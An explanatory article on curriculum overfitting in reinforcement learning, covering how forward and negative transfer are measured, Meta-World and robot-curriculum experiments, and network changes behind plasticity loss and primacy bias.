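# Curriculum Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning: How Mastering an Early Task Can Block a Later One

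## What curriculum overfitting is and how to measure it

Curriculum overfitting occurs in reinforcement learning when an agent trains for too long on an easy task and then learns a harder one more slowly, or less well, than an agent that started on the hard task. The term has no settled definition in the research literature. Most of the evidence is published under related terms: negative transfer, in which earlier training makes later learning worse; loss of plasticity, a decline in a neural network's ability to learn from new data; and primacy bias, an agent's tendency to overfit to its earliest experience.

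### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for example, the positions of a robot's gripper and a cup), picks an action, and receives a reward, which is a numerical score for what just happened. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, usually written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Training changes the policy to increase the return, the sum of all rewards over an episode. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

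A reinforcement learning agent never sees the correct action. It learns that an action earns reward only by taking it, so it has to explore, which means taking actions whose results it can't yet predict. Policy entropy measures how spread out its choices are. A network with fresh random weights acts more or less at random, so its entropy is high. An agent that has mastered a task does nearly the same thing each time it meets the same situation, so its entropy is close to zero. Low entropy is fine for the current task but may make the next one harder to learn.

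Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so many algorithms also learn a value function, which estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state if it follows its current policy. Actor-critic algorithms use two networks. The actor chooses actions, the critic estimates how much reward will follow, and the actor shifts towards actions that turn out better than the critic estimated.

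Two actor-critic algorithms recur in the experiments on transfer between tasks. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which collects a batch of experience with the current policy and makes several passes of updates over it before collecting another. PPO clips the training objective so that moving an action's probability more than a set fraction from its old value (20 per cent in the best-scoring setting) brings no further gain. It can also add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the policy's actions are. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains on past experience stored in a replay buffer. Its actor maximises reward plus a weighted entropy term.

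### Why agents start on easy tasks

Many tasks give no reward until the very end, a condition researchers call sparse reward. On such tasks, a random policy may never reach a success to learn from. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is a standard example. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, a survey by Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), explains that the player must take a long sequence of specific actions to score the first points, and that the usual method of exploring by occasional random moves never got that far. Hosu and Rebedea, whose work the survey covers, started their agent from checkpoints in a human player's game. Some of these were close to a reward, so the agent could begin learning from there.

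A curriculum is a planned order of training tasks, usually from easy to hard. Starting close to the goal and working back is one form. Each step is called a stage, in which the agent trains on one task or one mix of tasks. The survey defines a curriculum more broadly, as a graph over samples of experience with arrows showing what should come before what, but a simple ordered list of tasks is the most common form. The survey's motivating example is Quick Chess, a children's game that begins with only pawns on a five-by-five board, then adds the king, and builds up to full chess.

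A good curriculum can determine whether an agent learns a task at all. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) describes a set of six environments of rising difficulty. An agent that trained only on the hardest one had a success rate of 0 per cent. Agents that worked through all six, or the last five, four or three, reached 100 per cent. An agent that trained on only the last two also had a success rate of 0 per cent, presumably because the fifth environment was too hard to start with.

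Curricula do not always help. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must respect safety limits, a curriculum made no difference on a navigation task called Point Goal, but it improved every algorithm but one on a reaching task.

A curriculum designer must also decide when each stage ends. According to Narvekar and colleagues, training usually stops when performance on the stage has levelled off, a natural rule that may well be a bad one. In *Learning Curriculum Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Narvekar and Stone (2019) trained agents on the game Ms. Pac-Man with a learned scheduler that picked the next practice task. In one version, the agent stayed on a practice task until it earned 35 per cent of the maximum score. In another, it left after five episodes, and the scheduler could send it back later. The brief visits worked, so training to convergence was unnecessary, but the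 experiment did not test whether it is harmful.

### An early warning

*Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) states the danger clearly. Its agents had to craft objects in a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, find their way through mazes, or walk along a cliff path. Each task came with a sketch, a short list of named subtasks such as "get wood". Each named subtask had its own small policy, shared by every task that included it. The longest tasks combined four or five subtasks and rewarded only the final result. A random policy essentially never reached that reward, so the agents had to begin on short tasks.

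Andreas and his co-authors warned that an agent that spends too long on easy tasks before it meets harder ones may overfit and learn subpolicies that no longer generalise. Their training rule was meant to avoid this. The agent begins with the tasks that have the shortest sketches. Once its average reward on each of them passes 0.8 (the maximum is 1), the limit on sketch length goes up by one. Within the limit, the rule samples each task in proportion to 1 minus its current average reward, so a task at 0.3 is sampled seven times as often as a task at 0.9.

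Both parts of the rule sped up learning when the team tested them separately. But those tests measured whether this kind of curriculum helps, not what happens when the easy stage lasts too long, so in 2017 the warning was only a sensible conjecture. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) has since raised the same concern about language models, suggesting that easy problems may use up exploration that the model will need for hard ones.

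### Measuring against a fresh start

To judge fairly whether earlier training made an agent worse at the later task, we compare it with a from-scratch baseline, an agent that starts with fresh random weights and trains only on the later task, with the same number of steps on it. Forward transfer is how much earlier training speeds up or slows down learning relative to this baseline. Transfer is negative when the agent with earlier training does worse than the baseline. *Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024) also uses "negative transfer" in this sense.

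A widely copied formula comes from Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm learns a series of manipulation tasks with one million steps on each. They plot the success rate on a task against training steps and take the area under the curve (AUC), scaled by the length of training. The AUC is then simply the average success rate over the whole training period, a number between 0 and 1. Forward transfer is

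FT = (AUC − AUC_scratch) / (1 − AUC_scratch)

The numerator is the gain over the from-scratch agent, and the denominator is the largest possible gain. So FT = 1 means the agent succeeded from its first step on the new task, FT = 0 means earlier training made no difference, and FT below 0 is negative transfer.

In an invented example, an agent that learns a door-opening task from scratch has an AUC of 0.60. A second agent first trains briefly on an easier task, pushing a button, and then reaches an AUC of 0.70 on the door task. Its forward transfer is (0.70 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = +0.25. A third agent trains on the button task for ten times as long and then reaches an AUC of only 0.40 on the door task, so its forward transfer is (0.40 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = −0.50. The second and third agents differ only in how long they trained on the button task, so the longer training made the transfer negative.

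The score cannot exceed +1, but it can fall below −1. The lowest possible score is −AUC_scratch / (1 − AUC_scratch), which is −1.5 for the door task and −9 for a task on which the from-scratch agent averages 0.90. One bad result on an easy task can therefore greatly lower an average over many tasks. If the from-scratch agent succeeds from the start, the formula divides by zero, and Wołczyk's team left out such trivial tasks. They also acknowledge that the score depends on the learning algorithm's settings, since a badly tuned from-scratch agent makes any earlier training look good.

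A single average also hides the shape of the curve. An AUC of 0.40 could belong to an agent that is only delayed, failing for 600,000 steps and then succeeding every time, or to one that is blocked and stays at 40 per cent permanently. It therefore helps to report other measures from the survey by Narvekar and colleagues alongside the AUC, especially the time an agent takes to reach a chosen success rate and the level at which it settles.

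Some papers also use "forward transfer" for measures that don't involve an agent trained from scratch. In *ACCRUE* (2026), which concerns robots that learn tasks in sequence, it is the average success rate during training on the new task, and readers have to compare it with the single-task figure themselves. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) subtract the success rate at the end of one set of tasks from the success rate at the start of the next. A result near zero means that the agent kept its performance across the switch, but not that it can go on learning. Their agents that trained on very diverse tasks lost little at each switch, then levelled off on the new tasks.

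### Two tests

In curriculum overfitting, training on an earlier stage of a curriculum hurts performance on a later one (negative transfer), and the harm grows with more training on the earlier stage. A claim of curriculum overfitting must therefore pass two tests: the agent must do worse on the later task than one trained on that task from scratch (the baseline test), and the harm must increase as the earlier stage gets longer (the length test). Three invented cases, with the door-opening agents in the top row, show why both tests are necessary.

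| Invented case | FT after a short earlier stage | FT after a long earlier stage | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button, then door | +0.25 | −0.50 | Curriculum overfitting |
| Unsuitable earlier task | −0.30 | −0.30 | Negative transfer at any length |
| Overlong but harmless practice | +0.50 | +0.25 | Wasted training; still better than from scratch |

Published results often cover only the baseline test, as in *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (2026). In that study, an agent that first learned to reach for a target needed about 1.5 to 1.6 million steps to get to 70 per cent success at picking up an object with an obstacle in the way. An agent trained from scratch needed about 1.3 million and settled at a slightly higher success rate, roughly 80 per cent against 76 to 78. Early reaching practice does not always slow later learning, since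 the same reaching task followed by pushing cut the time to learn a sliding task with an obstacle from more than two million steps to about half a million. The lag on the picking task is small and rests on three runs. Before calling it curriculum overfitting, one would want to see it shrink with less reaching practice and grow with more.

Curriculum overfitting has a close parallel in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. *Does Optimal Source Task Performance Imply Optimal Pre-training for a Target Task?* (2021) examines whether too many rounds of training on one set of images leave a network in a state too specific to that set. The paper checks this by having the network relearn the original task. If the network has over-specialised, the extra training should harm its learning of other tasks but not its relearning of the original.

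The length test, which checks whether a longer earlier stage hurts later learning, is meaningful only under weak transfer. The survey by Narvekar and colleagues distinguishes weak transfer, which ignores the time spent on earlier tasks, from strong transfer, which counts it. Under strong transfer, a longer earlier stage looks worse because it adds steps, so any curriculum would seem to overfit if that stage ran long enough. Weak transfer leaves those steps out, so a worse result means the extra practice itself did harm.

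The training set-up can lower the score by itself. Wołczyk's team moved agents from each task to every task, including itself, where one would expect a large benefit. Some of those same-task scores were rather small, mainly because the set-up emptied the replay buffer at every switch. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a similar explanation for why an agent that keeps training on the task it has just learned may not show the high transfer one would expect: the buffer starts empty, the network's output layer is reset, and the agent's first experience after the switch comes from nearly random actions. An effect like this should appear whether the earlier stage was short or long, as in the middle row of the table, so varying the length helps to detect it. Repeating the runs matters too. *Continual World* typically used 20 random seeds, and it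 marks the scores whose 90 per cent confidence interval includes zero.

### Failures that look similar

Overfitting in reinforcement learning usually means that an agent has memorised its training levels, so it solves the mazes it practised in but fails in new ones of the same kind. *Human Decision Makings on Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Difficulty Adjustment* (2022) traces this to environments that vary little or not at all, and counters it by randomising the layouts. To test for it, researchers freeze the agent's weights and run it on unseen levels. Curriculum overfitting shows up only when the agent's weights can still change and it fails to learn a later task. An agent could solve every unseen easy maze and still be poor at learning hard ones. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) lists training on progressively harder tasks among the ways to counter ordinary overfitting, but this practice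 can cause curriculum overfitting. Catastrophic forgetting is the reverse problem, in which training on a later task destroys skill at an earlier one.

An agent may also fail a later task because the task is too hard. The agent that trained on only the two hardest of the six environments failed completely, but so did the agent that trained on the hardest one alone. The earlier stage made no measurable difference. To rule out this explanation before their main experiments, Ahn and colleagues picked 24 robot manipulation tasks and confirmed that an agent could learn each from scratch, with a success rate close to 100 per cent, within three million steps. If an agent fails on one of those tasks after training on another, difficulty cannot be the reason.

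Curricula are most useful for tasks that no agent can learn from scratch, but on those tasks the from-scratch baseline cannot reveal harm from a long easy stage. AUC_scratch is 0, so the formula reduces to FT = AUC, and forward transfer can never fall below zero. The only informative comparison left is between agents that spent different amounts of time on the earlier stage. If a short stage leads to success on the hard task and a long one leads to failure, the extra practice did the harm, even though the from-scratch agent does no better than the one that failed.

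## Experiments in which an earlier task blocks a later one

Ahn and colleagues ran hundreds of experiments to see whether learning one task can block learning another. They used 24 tasks from Meta-World, a suite of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, after checking that an agent could learn each of the 24 from scratch.

### Sweeping, pushing and closing a window

For their main demonstration, Ahn's team trained an agent on three tasks in sequence, with three million steps on each. The arm first sweeps a puck into a hole (sweep-into), then pushes a puck past a wall to a target (push-wall), and finally slides a window shut (window-close). The team ran the sequence with both SAC and PPO.

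At each switch the team fine-tuned the agent, meaning that it kept training from its existing weights, with none frozen and no penalty for changing them. Many methods for learning tasks in sequence protect old skills by limiting how far the weights can move, which can interfere with new learning. These agents had no such limits, so they could forget everything they had learned about sweeping.

Both agents failed push-wall completely. An agent with fresh weights learns it within the same three million steps with either algorithm. Ahn's team measured the fresh agent's success rate at close to 100 per cent in one experiment and around 80 per cent in another. The agents that had failed push-wall did far better on the next task, window-close, although how much better depended on the algorithm.

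### What the recovery implies

After three million steps of sweeping, the agent failed on push-wall but went on to learn window-close. Ahn's team concluded that whether an agent can learn a task depends on which task came before it. They ruled out a general loss of plasticity, the network's ability to learn, because it should have hurt window-close too. Two other results support their conclusion: standard measures of plasticity gave conflicting readings during push-wall, and four published treatments for loss of plasticity left the success rate well below that of a fresh agent.

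The agent's recovery on window-close rules out permanent, general damage, but some temporary damage could still have contributed to its failure on push-wall. The agent spent three million steps failing to push a puck before it started window-close, and that training may have undone the effects of the earlier sweeping. Window-close may also be an easier task that even a damaged network can learn.

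Negative transfer can depend on the particular pair of tasks, so testing a curriculum on a single later task is a poor way to tell whether the earlier training did harm. Testing this agent only on window-close would have shown little wrong with it.

### The 780 two-task runs

Ahn's team then looked for the same effect across many pairs of tasks. Testing every ordered pair of the 24 tasks would have meant 552 pairs for each algorithm, so the team sorted the tasks into eight groups by the first word of their names: Button, Door, Faucet, Handle, Plate, Push, Sweep and Window. Each group has two to four tasks. The team grouped them only to save computing time, and tasks that share a first word can still be very different.

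The team picked three groups, Plate, Push and Sweep, and paired each with every one of the eight groups, in both orders. That makes 48 combinations, or 39 without repeats. For each combination and each of ten random seeds, they drew one task from each group (two different tasks if the groups were the same) and trained an agent on one and then the other, for three million steps each. With two algorithms, this came to 780 runs.

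The score for each run is the agent's success rate on the later task minus the success rate of an agent that learned the same task from scratch. The team averaged this score over episodes and seeds. Unlike forward transfer, the score can't fall below −1. A score of −1 means that the agent never succeeded at the later task, while the agent that learned it from scratch always did.

With SAC, the three groups behaved quite differently. Plate tasks rarely did harm when they came first and rarely suffered when they came second. Push tasks did little harm to the tasks that followed them, but did badly when they came after something else. Sweep tasks both did harm and suffered it. (This makes the gap in the recovery argument harder to ignore. If sweeping tends to harm whatever follows it, the long failure on push-wall may have helped clear the way for window-close.)

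Dissimilarity between the two tasks, which Ahn's team blames for the harm, can't fully explain it. Dissimilarity is the same in both directions, but the Push results are lopsided, so the order of the tasks must matter too. The team also did not measure similarity, beyond sorting tasks by name.

*Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar lopsided pattern in Meta-World tasks. Most pairs of tasks had negative transfer. A few tasks helped most tasks learned after them, but three of those did worse than training from scratch when learned after almost any other task. The forward transfer formula penalizes tasks that are easy to learn from scratch, which may explain some of this.

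Ahn's team also found that harm was common outside robot-arm tasks when they repeated the two-task experiment on 24 pairs from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated physics problems such as balancing a pole on a cart. The pairs used seven tasks that an agent can learn from scratch within a million steps. With SAC, a task in which a simulated fish must turn itself upright rarely harmed the task that followed it but was often harmed when it came second. *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2025), the version of the work published at ICLR, extends the tests to Atari games.

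### Why PPO did worse than SAC

PPO suffered more than SAC in both sets of tasks. Ahn's team gave no reason for this, but their settings allow some educated guesses.

If poor exploration explains the result in the Meta-World runs, the PPO agent must have been exploring around the wrong behaviour, because its actions stayed noisy throughout training. Each PPO action included random noise whose standard deviation could not fall below 0.5, on a scale where actions run from −1 to 1. SAC's noise could shrink almost to nothing. PPO did have less incentive to keep trying new actions after mastering its first task, since it had no entropy bonus, while SAC had one that adjusted itself during training.

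SAC's replay buffer may also help. It held up to a million steps, so SAC could reuse one success in many updates, while PPO discarded each batch of 15,000 steps after using it. This seems likely to matter a lot if successes on the new task are rare, but the experiments don't test the buffer's effect separately.

Two other differences between PPO and SAC seem less important. PPO had the smaller network on Meta-World, with 128 units per layer against SAC's 256, but both had 1,024 on the DeepMind Control tasks and PPO still did worse. The team also used SAC to choose the 24 tasks. If PPO learns some of them less reliably from scratch, its score has less room to fall, which would understate its losses.

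### Eight tasks in a row

Ahn's team used the two-task results to build longer sequences expected to be easy or hard to learn. The Hard sequence has eight tasks, and six of the switches between them had caused negative transfer in the two-task runs. The Easy sequence uses only switches that had not. A third set, Random, shuffles eight tasks differently for each seed. The table gives the average change in success rate, compared with learning each task from scratch, for agents that simply kept training.

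| Sequence | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.096 | −0.379 |
| Random | −0.193 | −0.425 |
| Hard | −0.500 | −0.624 |

An average of −0.5 over eight tasks equals the total loss from failing four of them outright. The SAC results closely follow the two-task results, which suggests that testing pairs of tasks from a long sequence can predict much of the trouble in it. PPO's results are harder to predict, since it lost more than a third of its success rate even on the Easy sequence.

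The same experiment includes a control, the team's own method, Reset & Distill, which trains an agent with fresh weights on each new task. On the Hard sequence, this agent's average change was −0.041 with SAC and +0.025 with PPO. The other agents had the same tasks in the same order and the same number of steps, so the harm must have come from what they carried over in their weights.

### When the first task is the hard one

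The agents in these experiments had usually mastered the earlier task before it got in the way of the next, but a task can interfere even if the agent hasn't mastered it. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to park in four kinds of space: perpendicular, diagonal at 25 degrees, diagonal at 50 degrees, and parallel. The agents trained for 500,000 steps on each, using PPO, SAC or Drama, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains inside it.

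None of the three algorithms learned parallel parking, the hardest task, well, and PPO levelled off at around 60 per cent even with a million steps. Agents that started with perpendicular parking and finished with parallel got a slight head start on the next task from their early practice. When agents started with parallel parking, they ended up with lower success rates on the other three tasks than agents trained on each task alone. Nolle's team suggested that trying to learn parallel parking leaves a bias that makes the later tasks harder.

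The team also tested whether the network was too small to hold all four skills. When they picked a parking task at random for each episode, the same agents learned all four about as well as separate agents did, so the order of the tasks caused the problem. The averages come from five runs for PPO and SAC and three for Drama, which is enough to take the effect seriously but too few to put much weight on its size.

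This result supports using curricula, since the agents did better when they began with an easy task. The agents that did worse had never mastered their first task, so too much practice can't be the only cause of blocking. The order of training matters in language models too. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), training on maths before chat lowered a model's chat score by 9.6 points, while the reverse order lowered its maths score by only 1.3 points.

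### Two robots that learned to lift

The stages of a robot curriculum usually belong to one job, and a later stage may require the opposite of what an earlier one taught. In *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum*, An, De Vincenti and colleagues (2025) trained two four-legged robots, each with one arm, to pick up a box together, carry it to a target and put it down. They split the job into seven stages and trained a single policy on all of them with a version of PPO. The robots earn reward for the height of the box in the lifting stage, then for lowering it once it is over the target.

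Training got stuck at that point. An's team explained that PPO does poorly here because a policy that has learned to lift gives low probability to the actions needed for lowering. If the robots almost never lower the box together, PPO has almost no examples of this to learn from.

The rewards made the problem worse because getting the box to the target brought no immediate reward for the next step. Robots could earn more by staying in the carrying stage and collecting its rewards repeatedly. The share of episodes that ended in the carrying stage rose between training iterations 2,800 and 3,800.

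The team got the robots past the obstacle by changing the rewards during training. After each episode, the rewards for the stage the robots had reached by the end grow, and the rewards for the other stages shrink. The final policy succeeded in 90.3 per cent of 500 simulated trials. In the single-robot version of the job, a robot trained with an older scheme that lacked this kind of scaling reached the target but then stalled and never completed the job.

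It is a vivid example, but it is weaker evidence than the Meta-World experiments. The explanation is the team's interpretation of one representative training run, and it does not separate the two suspected causes. The policy may rarely try to lower the box because it has learned to lift, which would be negative transfer, or the rewards may make the target unattractive, in which case a fresh agent would have the same trouble. One could test this by starting some fresh robots with the box already held over the target and measuring how quickly they learn to put it down.

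An's team also compared their policy with a method that trains a separate policy for each stage of the single-robot job. That method succeeded in only 52.8 per cent of trials. In the first stage, its robot learned to keep its body close to the box, ready to grasp, and that position made lifting harder to learn. The early stage interfered through the position it left the robot in, without passing on any weights.

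### A walking robot that did better without the curriculum

An older example appears in the results of Tidd, Hudson and Cosgun (2020), in *Guided Curriculum Learning for Walking Over Complex Terrain*. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to cross five kinds of terrain, with a separate PPO policy for each. The full curriculum has three stages:

1. The terrain gets harder in ten steps, while outside forces hold the robot upright and pull its joints towards a simple, hand-designed walking motion.
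2. The terrain stays at its hardest, and the guiding forces shrink to 65 per cent of their previous strength at each step until they are almost gone.
3. Random shoves of increasing strength hit the robot, to make it steadier.

The robot moves up a level when it reaches the end of the course three times in a row. To find out what the first two stages contribute, the team left out one or both and tested each policy on the hardest terrain with no guiding forces. The scores are the percentage of the course the robot covered, over 500 trials.

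| Training | Flat | Gaps | Hurdles | Stairs | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 79.4 | 12.8 | 10.3 | 12.4 | 13.4 |
| Stage 1 only | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 11.5 | 14.2 |
| Stage 2 only | 88.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 43.9 | 1.9 |
| Both stages | 89.8 | 69.5 | 79.0 | 55.8 | 58.1 |

The surprising number is the 5.5 per cent on flat ground. It is easy to misread. One might assume that this robot learned to walk with the guiding forces and then fell over when it lost them. In fact, leaving out Stage 2 meant that there were no guiding forces at any point. The robot had an ordinary easy-to-hard terrain curriculum, and it covered 5.5 per cent of the course, while a robot that started on the hardest terrain covered 79.4 per cent. ("Flat" is a little generous, because the course has bends.)

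That looks like negative transfer from an easy start, but it may have other causes. Without guiding forces, the robots learned to hop on one leg. On the flat course, the robot trained with no curriculum hopped most of the way, while the others lost their balance after the first hop. Whether a robot learns a slightly better or worse way of hopping may be partly luck, and 500 trials of a finished policy don't show how another training run would have turned out. The robot with the terrain curriculum may also never have reached the hardest bends in training, because it had to succeed three times in a row to move to harder terrain.

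Training with Stage 2 alone also did worse than training with no curriculum, but for a different reason. On gaps, hurdles and steps, the robot started on the hardest terrain with full support and never did well enough for the support to be reduced. When tested without support, it covered less than 2 per cent of the course. It had never trained without support, so its failure isn't evidence that one task blocked another.

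### Earlier tasks that helped

In many cases, the early task helped with the later one. In *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent learned to reach one goal in a small grid and then had to learn to reach another. The experiment tested whether the earlier training would help, by teaching general skills for reaching goals, or hurt, by biasing the agent towards the first goal. The agent with earlier training needed about 6,816 episodes to learn the second goal, 21 per cent fewer than the 8,620 needed by an agent without it, and ended with a better total reward.

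That agent had a higher level that made the plan and a lower level that carried it out. Moving around the grid takes the same skill whatever the goal, so the lower level could reuse what it had learned.

Similarity between the tasks seems to matter for robot arms too. In *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition*, practice at picking up objects was consistently better preparation for sliding an object around an obstacle than practice at reaching. Picking up and sliding both involve touching and moving an object, while reaching does not. On simpler sliding and pushing tasks without an obstacle, a single earlier task mainly gave a modest boost at the start of training.

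These results are compatible with those of Ahn and colleagues, whose Plate tasks rarely did harm with SAC. A shared skill is a plausible reason for an early task to help with a later one, but it doesn't reliably predict that it will. Sweeping a puck and pushing a puck seem closely related, yet an agent that had learned to sweep a puck into a hole could not learn to push one past a wall.

### Does a longer early stage make it worse?

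The Meta-World experiments pass the baseline test for curriculum overfitting, since the agents did worse than fresh ones. They don't address the length test, because Ahn's team trained for three million steps on every task. Nolle's team also used a fixed length, 500,000 steps for every parking task in their sequences, so neither experiment shows whether a shorter first stage would have done less harm.

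Tidd's team compared two schedules for weakening the forces that guided a robot during training. One weakened them after three successes in a row, and the other weakened them by 0.5 per cent after every episode, whether or not the robot succeeded. If too much practice on the supported task were the main danger, the fixed schedule should have done better, because it never holds a robot at a stage until it succeeds. It did do better on flat ground, where the robot covered 97.7 per cent of the course against 89.8 with the success-based schedule, and the two were level on steps. But it did much worse on gaps (15.2 per cent against 69.5), hurdles (22.8 against 79.0) and stairs (38.7 against 55.8), where leaving a stage too early was the bigger problem. The test provides little evidence about staying too long, because the team chose a fixed rate that was similar overall to the success-based one.

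In a second comparison, on the pick-and-place robots, a rival method made the policy for each stage converge before training on the next began. It reached a 91.2 per cent success rate, close to the 93.6 per cent of An's team, but it needed more training, and its robots took 13.25 seconds to finish the job instead of 10.78. They also carried the box with the arm stuck out to one side, which risked tipping them over. An's team traced this habit to the lifting stage, where the policy had learned to lift without regard for carrying. This fits the idea that learning an early stage thoroughly leaves habits that are hard to change, although the two methods differ in too many other ways to attribute the problems to the length of the stage alone.

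A simple, direct test would be to train agents on sweep-into for 300,000, one million or three million steps, then train each of them on push-wall for the same three million steps. Failure on push-wall would count as curriculum overfitting only if it got worse with more training on sweep-into.

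## How long training can make a network learn less readily

An agent may fail a later task because its network has lost plasticity, the ability to keep learning. This loss builds up during training, which would explain why a longer earlier stage does more harm.

Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey whose 2026 version covers about fifty remedies, define the loss against a fresh start, much as forward transfer does. One network trains on a series of tasks and then on a final task. A second network, with fresh random weights, trains on the final task alone, with the same optimiser and budget. Then

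loss of plasticity = (first network's error on the final task) − (second network's error on it)

A positive result means the experienced network learned the final task less well. The definition covers only how well a network fits the data it gets. A reinforcement learning agent also has to find useful data, so it can fail a task even if its network is as plastic as a new one.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, keep exploration out of the measurement altogether. At intervals during training, they shift the network's own outputs by random amounts between −1 and 1, and train it to match the shifted outputs for a set number of steps. Plasticity is the share of the error that this training removes:

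P = (error before − error after) / error before

A score near 1 means the network can still change its outputs almost freely, and a score near 0 means it can barely change them.

### Five changes inside the network

The first change is that some units stop responding to their inputs. A unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training corrects a unit's incoming weights in proportion to the slope of the activation function, which for ReLU is zero when the total is negative. If the total is negative for every input in the data, the unit always outputs zero and its incoming weights get no correction, so it stays inactive.

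The standard measure of this scores each unit against the others in its layer:

s = (unit's average output, ignoring sign) / (average output of all units in the layer, ignoring sign)

A unit is dormant if its score s is at or below a chosen threshold τ. For example, if a layer's four units have average outputs of 2.4, 1.5, 0.1 and 0, the layer average is 1, so each unit's score equals its average output. With τ = 0.1, the last two units are dormant, which is half the layer.

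Units can also become less useful while staying active. The tanh function flattens out near −1 and 1, so a tanh unit stuck at 1 has a slope close to zero and barely learns. A ReLU unit whose totals are all positive keeps learning, but it acts as a plain linear function and adds nothing to the range of functions the network can represent. A change of task can cause this damage directly, according to work that Klein and colleagues review. The network first has to unlearn its old outputs, and the updates it makes while doing so can push a unit's totals up or down for all the data at once.

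The second change is a fall in feature rank. The last layer before the output turns each state s into a list of numbers φ(s), its features, and the critic's estimate is a weighted sum of them. To measure how varied the features are, researchers stack the features of many states into a matrix and compute its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d, which show how much the features vary along each independent direction. The effective rank is the smallest k for which

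(σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is a small tolerance. With singular values of 10, 5, 4 and 1 and δ = 0.1, the effective rank is 3, because the first three make up 19/20 of the total. When the rank is low, different states get similar features. If a puck in front of a wall and a puck behind it look nearly the same to the last layer, the critic will struggle to give them different values.

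The third change is weight growth, measured by the norm ‖θ‖, the length of the vector of all the weights. Large weights can shrink the effective size of each training step. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, give the effective learning rate, for a learning rate η, as

η / ‖θ‖² for plain gradient descent, and η / ‖θ‖ for optimisers such as Adam

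These formulas are exact if multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged, which is roughly true of networks with normalisation layers (layers that rescale signals to a standard size). In such a network, only the direction of the weight vector matters. If the weights triple in size, a step of a given length turns the vector only a third as far. The gradient is also a third as large, so plain gradient descent slows down ninefold. Adam largely cancels out the size of the gradient, so it slows down only threefold. Without normalisation, larger weights can instead produce larger gradients and unstable training.

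The fourth change is in the curvature of the error. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the error with respect to the weights, and its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, measures how sharply the error curves in the direction where it curves most. On a simple bowl-shaped error surface, a step in that direction increases the error once the learning rate η is more than 2/λ_max. Another proposed explanation is a fall in the Hessian's rank, which means that the error curves in fewer directions. Sharpness can't be the full explanation, though. In an Atari experiment that Klein and colleagues describe, an optimiser that seeks flat regions greatly reduced sharpness, but periodically resetting the network earned more reward despite leaving the error surface much sharper.

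The fifth change is in the optimiser. Adam, which is very widely used, keeps two running averages, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g
v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²
step = η × m / √v

(This leaves out a correction for the first steps and a small constant that prevents division by zero.) The average m adjusts to a new task within tens of updates, but v takes thousands. If the new task's gradients are ten times larger, Adam's steps grow to about five times normal within twenty updates. If the gradients are ten times smaller, the steps shrink to about a tenth of normal and are still about a sixth of normal after a thousand updates. One fix is to clear both averages when the task changes. Another, Adam-Rel, restarts only Adam's step counter and keeps the averages, which may preserve useful information in algorithms like PPO.

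These changes may well cause one another. Klein and colleagues propose a causal chain that starts with the critic, whose training targets depend on its own estimates and tend to grow as the agent improves. With a squared-error loss, large errors produce large gradients, which make the weights grow, and large weights lead to sharp curvature, saturated units and low rank. They present this chain as a hypothesis, since most of the evidence is correlational.

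### Primacy bias

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) gave a clear early demonstration that excess training can lastingly impair an agent. They used the SAC algorithm to train agents to make a simulated four-legged robot run. One agent trained normally, with one update per step. The other collected 100 data points, made 100,000 updates on them, and then continued with normal training. The second agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million new steps.

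Nobody trains agents like that in practice, so the team also tried a milder version, with nine updates per step throughout. This agent also did badly. The team then gave the failing agent's stored experience to an agent with fresh weights, which learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected good enough data but couldn't learn from it.

Their remedy was to reset some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. They tested it with SAC and with two algorithms that learn from images, SPR on Atari games and DrQ on simulated robots. The scores below are averages over the middle half of runs, on each benchmark's own scale.

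| Algorithm | Layers reset | Steps between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | All | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
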